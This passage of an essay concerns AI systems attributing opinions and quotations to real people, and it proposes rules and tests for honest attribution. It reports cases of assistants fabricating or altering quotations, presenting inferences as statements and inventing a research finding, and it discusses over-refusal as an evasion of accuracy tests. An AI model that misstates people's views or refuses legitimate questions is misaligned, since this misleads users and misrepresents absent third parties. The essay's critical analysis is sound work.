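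To test accuracy, the researchers could instead have shown Dennett each of the model's answers after he had written his own, and asked whether he agreed with it wholly or in part. They could have asked separately whether he would once have agreed. They could also have compared the model's four answers to each question with one another, because if two of them conflict, at least one misstates his view.

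Schwitzgebel thinks giving more weight to recent writings might have prevented the mistake about robots, but warns that relying too heavily on a few texts could make the answers unstable. Simply telling a model the date may not be enough. Zhang and Ma added the date and the events of the time to prompts using survey data from the COVID-19 pandemic, and accuracy barely changed.

In a long answer, a twin can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a single overall score hides this. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) told models to write as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. One essay described a steady, uneventful day, while another swung between delight in company and a wish to be alone. Both averaged out as neutral, and only scoring each sentence separately revealed the difference. The personalities were invented and the models are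 old, but a twin could similarly get a good average if it overstated a person's support for a policy in one paragraph and their doubts in another.

### Speaking in a real person's name

Simulation can still be useful when everyone knows what it is. A researcher can try out a questionnaire on twins before paying people to answer it. A student can ask a simulated Dennett for an objection to an essay, which may be good even if Dennett would never have made it. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him, argues that such systems have to trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote the person, but most users want it to combine ideas or take up new subjects. The more it does this, the less anyone can learn about the person from its answers.

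These uses don't require presenting the answer as the person's actual view, so labeling it clearly as a prediction would take away little of their value. The label would also have to include what the prediction is based on, since twins built only from demographics are much weaker than those built from an interview. The main objection is that labels get lost. Someone can copy a simulated answer into an email as easily as a real quotation, and readers are more likely to remember the person's name than the label.

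A disclaimer can also fail to address the actual complaint, as a 2026 dispute over the writing assistant Grammarly showed. Its "Expert Review" feature offered AI-generated comments on a user's text, linked to real academics, journalists and authors. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, they included Stephen King and Steven Pinker as well as little-known scholars, some of them dead, and the company does not appear to have asked any of them for permission. The company called them "inspiration" for the advice, according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit*.

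On 11 March the journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York. Her complaint alleges that the company used well-known people's names and identities without consent and made them its unpaid experts (Atkins, 2026, *Grammarly Hit With Class Action Over 'Expert Review' AI Tool*). Superhuman withdrew the Expert Review feature the same day. No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

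*Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the product's disclaimer that the experts had no affiliation with Grammarly and had not endorsed it. The disclaimer addresses whether King had a contract with the company, but not whether he would have made the comments users received under his name, which they would more likely want to know.

Superhuman's chief executive promised to redesign the feature and give experts more control over how it represents them, according to the claims website ClaimDepot. Getting experts' permission would address the complaint about using their names. But an expert who agrees still won't have read each user's text, so every comment would still be a prediction of what they might have said.

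## Rules for honest attribution

A false attribution can harm both the user who relies on it and the person it misrepresents, who is usually not there to object. Newsrooms have long had rules that protect both. AI developers' published guidance mostly covers honesty towards the user, and the law protects the misrepresented person only against some kinds of harm.

### Newsroom standards

When Ars Technica retracted an article containing AI-invented quotations in February 2026, it restated its rule that direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said. This rule arguably allows tidied quotations, because a sentence can reflect a remark without repeating it word for word. Under the New York Times's stricter *Guidelines on Integrity*, readers should be able to assume that the speaker said every word inside the quotation marks, and a reporter who finds the wording unsuitable must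 paraphrase it.

The Times also bars freelancers from submitting anything AI tools have generated, modified or enhanced, according to a reminder that Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. An AI assistant can't follow a rule against using AI, so it needs rules about the content of its answers.

The EBU's toolkit requires full and partial quotations to match the cited source exactly and name the right speaker. The assistant must also attribute opinions clearly and convey how certain a statement is. It should describe speakers adequately, too. In one answer about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. The toolkit lists both an over-confident tone and refusing a legitimate news question as failures, so an assistant can't meet the standard by refusing to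 answer. But the toolkit covers news reporting and has no category for predicting a view that someone never stated.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An invented quotation clearly violates that principle, but it is less clear whether a tidied quotation does.

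An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), shows how the company has applied the principle in detail. It has been superseded, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The 2025 version prohibits models from misleading users or third parties, either by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

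In one of its examples, which is close to an attribution, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should give the reasons that reports suggest, mark its own ideas as possibilities, and add that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating a motive as fact violates the guideline, and so does replying only that it's all speculation.

Another instruction, to leave out any inessential detail the model is unsure of, works less well for attributions. Suppose a model remembers that Maria Lindqvist, the fictional councillor, would vote for a car charge once some buses were running, but not which buses. If it leaves out the buses as an inessential detail, it turns a conditional promise into an unconditional one. It would do better to report that she set a condition about buses and that it can't confirm the details.

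Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should avoid even white lies, as well as false impressions created through selective emphasis or technically true statements. That would cover the summary of Tom Adeyemi's article that gave the reader the wrong idea of his position even though every claim in the summary had support. The constitution also says that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't imply endorsing it, so Claude can report a belief honestly without sharing it.

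Neither the constitution's honesty section nor OpenAI's 2025 sections on lying and uncertainty contain a rule for quotation marks or for how far a paraphrase can move from the original. A model has to work this out from general principles. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of those in the new Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

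### Legal reference points

The leading American case on altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had quoted the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson as likening himself to an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that does not appear on her tapes. As a public figure, Masson had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words doesn't prove knowledge of falsity unless the change materially alters the meaning. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

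The Court also rejected a more lenient rule that would have protected an altered quotation if it was a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. It reasoned that readers take quotation marks to mean they are getting the speaker's words rather than the writer's interpretation. ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" might be a rational interpretation of Justin Trudeau's remark, but it still shouldn't be presented as a quotation from him.

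The law is more permissive than the Times's rule. Changing "greenery" to "landscaping", as one newspaper did in Adrienne Lehrer's study, would break the rule but probably wouldn't matter in court. Defamation law also doesn't cover most false attributions of opinion, because they don't damage the person's reputation. Reporting that Lindqvist supports a car charge when she opposes one misinforms voters without accusing her of anything disgraceful.

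Courts are still working out how defamation law applies to AI. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court's reasons included OpenAI's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a later suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. One issue in that suit is how to prove actual malice when AI tools generated the statements.

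European data-protection law applies more broadly because it doesn't require damage to a reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A claim about a named living person's opinions is normally personal data. A dated claim such as "Lindqvist supported a charge in 2024" stays accurate if she later changes her mind, unlike "Lindqvist supports a charge". The British regulator also advises organisations to record an AI system's inferences about people as statistical guesses rather than facts.

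Correcting an error in a language model is harder than correcting one in a database. In a 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb said OpenAI had told a public figure that it could block ChatGPT's wrong answers about their date of birth but couldn't correct them.

### Eight candidate rules

The table proposes eight rules, based on these standards and on the errors that researchers have found.

| Rule | Error it prevents | Test |
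|---|---|---|
| Use quotation marks only for checked words | Fabricated and altered quotations | Compare every quotation with its source and count any changed word as a failure |
| Separate what the person said from what the system infers | Inferences reported as statements | Ask readers to sort the answer's claims into "said" and "inferred", then check against the source |
| Keep the person's strength and conditions | Overstated or unconditional positions | Supply two texts that differ only in a hedge or condition, and check that the answers differ in the same way |
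| Date the view | Outdated positions reported as current | Supply an old and a new interview in both orders, and check that the answer doesn't change |
| Name the source and the speaker | Wrong speakers and claims nobody can check | Give a reader two minutes to find the supporting passage |
| Report views that seem false without silently correcting them | Beliefs replaced by the facts | Supply paired texts with a true and a false claim, and compare how faithfully the system reports each |
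| Say when the record is missing | Invented positions | Ask about subjects the person has never discussed, mixed with some they have |
| Label simulation | Predictions repeated as real statements | Copy single sentences out of the answer and ask readers whether the person said them |

The first rule means that a model shouldn't put even a famous line in quotation marks unless it has looked up the words. This will sometimes make an answer duller, but neither the model nor the reader can reliably tell which remembered quotations are exact. Software that inserts quotations by pointer satisfies the rule automatically, as long as nobody edits the text afterwards.

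Inferences about a person's views cause trouble because they are often reasonable. ChatGPT reported that Janne Toivonen, a journalist at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, had written that Viktor Orbán weakened the independence of Hungary's judiciary. The EBU found that Toivonen's article didn't discuss this. Someone who criticises Orbán's concentration of power may well also believe he weakened the judiciary, but a reader should be able to see that the assistant inferred it.

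Changing a single word can change a position's strength. A source had suggested that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "preparation" for a presidential campaign, and ChatGPT changed this to "experience". A candidate can prepare in a few months, but gaining experience takes years. Testing with pairs of texts, one using each word, would catch a system that gives the same answer for both.

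Giving the date of a source helps the reader even when the system misses a later statement. Copilot answered that Sweden was not yet in NATO and accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden had joined in 2024. If the answer had begun "As of 2023", the reader would at least have known to check. Similarly, if a system dates a position it takes from an old interview, the reader knows to check whether the person has since changed their mind.

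The source that reports a claim is often not the one that made it. Copilot attributed an analysis of climate change and forest fires to the German broadcaster ZDF, but ZDF was reporting a claim by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Copilot could correctly have linked to ZDF while crediting Barnes with the claim. Links matter most when the reader knows little about the subject. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops. Claude wrote that poetry boosted memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory. Illingworth spotted the error only because he knew the paper. He now asks for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes.

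The rule on false views still allows corrections, provided the assistant makes them openly in a separate sentence. When a user brings up the idea that the Earth is flat, the 2025 Model Spec recommends acknowledging that some people believe it and then giving the scientific consensus. If the assistant mixed the correction into its report of the view, the user would get a wrong account of what those people believe. Leaving out a correction can also mislead, for example if someone asks for a doctor's opinion because they plan to act on it.

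When there is no record of a person's position, a model's wording should show whether it didn't search, searched and found nothing, or found that the person declined to comment. Perplexity treated missing information as a denial when a journalist from the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found no information in material from the website 1tv.ge and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not done so.

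Labels are easiest to lose when a model speaks in the first person, because "She would probably support the tax" becomes "I support the tax," which drops the "would probably." Satire needs similar care, because an invented quotation from a real politician may reach readers who don't know it began as a joke. The 2025 Model Spec lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, but that reasoning covers only the user.

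Testers should score the rules separately and include plenty of questions with documented answers. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would pass most of the tests.

### One question answered badly and well

This example, including Maria Lindqvist, is invented. In March 2024, Lindqvist told the *Harbour Gazette*, "I think a charge on cars in the old town would clean up the air, and I would vote for one once the night buses are running." In March 2025, she told the paper, "I have changed my mind. I will vote against any charge. More people here drive electric cars every year, and those put nothing into the air."

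In 2026 a user asks why Lindqvist wants to charge cars in the old town, and whether she would ban them altogether. A poor answer might read:

> Lindqvist strongly supports the idea. "A charge on cars in the old town will clean up the air," she told the *Harbour Gazette*. Since she cares so much about clean air, she would also back a complete ban.

The first sentence accepts the question's false premise, drops her condition and gives no date. The second sentence alters her words, and the last presents a guess as her view. A better answer would be:

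> In the latest statement I found, from March 2025, she told the *Harbour Gazette*, "I will vote against any charge." Her reason was that more local people drive electric cars, which she said put nothing into the air. (Electric cars have no exhaust, but their tyres and brakes release particles.) In March 2024 she had told the same paper that she thought a charge would clean up the air in the old town, and that she would vote for it "once the night buses are running". I found no statement from her about banning cars. Someone who opposes a charge might well oppose a ban too, but that is my guess.

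This answer is almost three times as long as the first, which some users won't want. A voice assistant could shorten it:

> She did in 2024, on condition that the night buses ran first, but in March 2025 she told the *Harbour Gazette* that she would vote against any charge. I found nothing from her about a ban.

This version is shorter than the poor answer and still follows the rules. It leaves out her mistaken reason for changing her mind, so it doesn't need the correction. It keeps the reversal because without it the user would think she holds the opposite of her current position.

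### Exact words or tidied speech

Many journalists tidy quotations out of fairness. Nearly everyone hesitates, repeats words and abandons sentences when talking, so a strict transcript can make an intelligent person look foolish. It can be especially unfair to someone speaking a second language. Official transcripts are often tidied too, so a quotation copied exactly from one may still differ from what the person said.

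Hedges can look like filler. Suppose Adeyemi tells a meeting, "I'd, you know, I'd maybe lose a third of them." An editor could delete "you know" and the repeated "I'd" without changing his meaning, but deleting "maybe" would make him sound certain. "I think" is harder to judge, because some people use it to express doubt and others say it out of habit. A reporter who was in the room may know whether the speaker was expressing doubt, but a model working from a transcript usually can't distinguish the two. Models also already tend to make people sound more certain than they are.

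A model also has less need to tidy quotations, since it can instantly paraphrase awkward speech. AI systems should therefore follow the stricter rule and either copy the words exactly or remove the quotation marks. An interviewee who wants a cleaner version can approve one, and the publication can tell readers that it edited the interview.

### Charitable reconstruction or literal report

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended rules for fair criticism, adapted from ones he credited to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that the person replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement and anything learned from the other person, and only then begin the criticism.

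Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and endorse. This is a good way to explain a debate because it prevents easy victories over badly worded arguments and helps users understand why sensible people disagree with them.

Charitably improving an argument is riskier when reporting what a named person thinks. Lindqvist's claim that electric cars put nothing into the air is false, and a charitable model might replace it with a better argument: electric cars pollute less than petrol cars, so a charge would achieve less every year as drivers switch. Lindqvist might gladly adopt this version, but if she hadn't thought of it, it wasn't her reason. A voter who wants to know how well she understands air pollution would get the wrong impression.

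Models can also apply charity unevenly, as when they softened the AfD's language more than other parties'. Softening hides a party's tone from voters who may care about it.

A purely literal report can also mislead, because people misspeak, use irony and leave obvious things unsaid. If a minister says "million" when the rest of her speech makes it clear that she meant "billion", reporting only the slip would misrepresent her position.

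Charity should help a model choose between meanings that the words and their context can support. It shouldn't supply new reasons or remove real mistakes. If the model has a better argument, it can add it after reporting the original, with a phrase such as "A stronger version of her argument would be…" A tester could check this by showing the person each sentence and asking separately "Is this what you meant?" and "Do you agree with it?" If the person answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, the sentence improves on their position and doesn't belong in a report of it.

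### Answering or abstaining

OpenAI's 2025 ranking places no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't settle how sure a model has to be before it answers. A simple calculation helps. Give a right answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0 and a wrong answer a value of −*c*, where *c* is how bad an error is compared with how good a right answer is. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile when:

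*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If an error does four times that much harm, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

Two earlier tests produced results on opposite sides of most reasonable thresholds for answering. When GPT-5.1 named an author for a short quotation from memory, it was right only about 31% of the time. Guessing with that accuracy is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled German parties' positions without a relevant document, 93% of its answers matched the official stance. Those answers would be worth giving unless a wrong answer did more than 13 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

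The person whose view is being reported might set the threshold *c* much higher than the user would. If a model misstates a councillor's position on a bus lane, the user loses little, but the councillor may lose a vote and never gets the chance to correct the answer. Hedging protects her less than it protects the user, because "She may support a ban" can still start a rumour. For a private person, or for an accusation of extreme views, the threshold should be close to certainty.

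Abstaining also does harm, because if assistants refuse to discuss little-known candidates, voters will hear mostly about famous ones. In most cases the model can report what it has evidence for instead of guessing or abstaining. "In 2024 she said she would vote for a charge, and I haven't found anything later" is useful even if the model doesn't know her current view. It is also better than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, because it tells the user what to look for.

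### Does simulating a living person require consent?

People have long predicted what others would think without asking their permission. A lawyer predicts how a judge will react to an argument, and a candidate rehearses a debate against a colleague playing the opponent. If AI systems needed consent to do the same, politicians could block unflattering predictions about how they would vote and permit flattering ones. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since anyone can ask a general-purpose model to imitate a well-known writer.

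A simulation of a person can be available to millions of people at any hour, in a style that resembles the person's own. The person can't check every response, yet may have to answer for them. A company can also sell the imitation in competition with the person's own work, a concern that applies to Grammarly's "Expert Review" feature. Simulating a private person may also involve collecting messages or posts never meant for this use.

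The need for consent should depend on what the system does with the prediction. A third-person forecast of how a senator will probably vote shouldn't require her consent if it is based on her public record and labelled as a forecast. A product that speaks in the first person as a living person should require that person's consent, particularly if it uses their name to attract users. Simulating a private individual should also require consent, except perhaps when a user is only rehearsing a difficult conversation and keeps the result private. Parody of public figures should be exempt, provided the audience can tell it is parody.

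Permission doesn't make a simulation accurate, so even people who consent should be able to see the answers others get from their simulation, correct it and withdraw it. They should also be free to disagree with it. The new Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same caution should apply to people who aren't in the conversation. If a simulation of Lindqvist supports a ban on cars and Lindqvist votes against it, she never took the earlier position, so she hasn't changed her mind or broken a promise.
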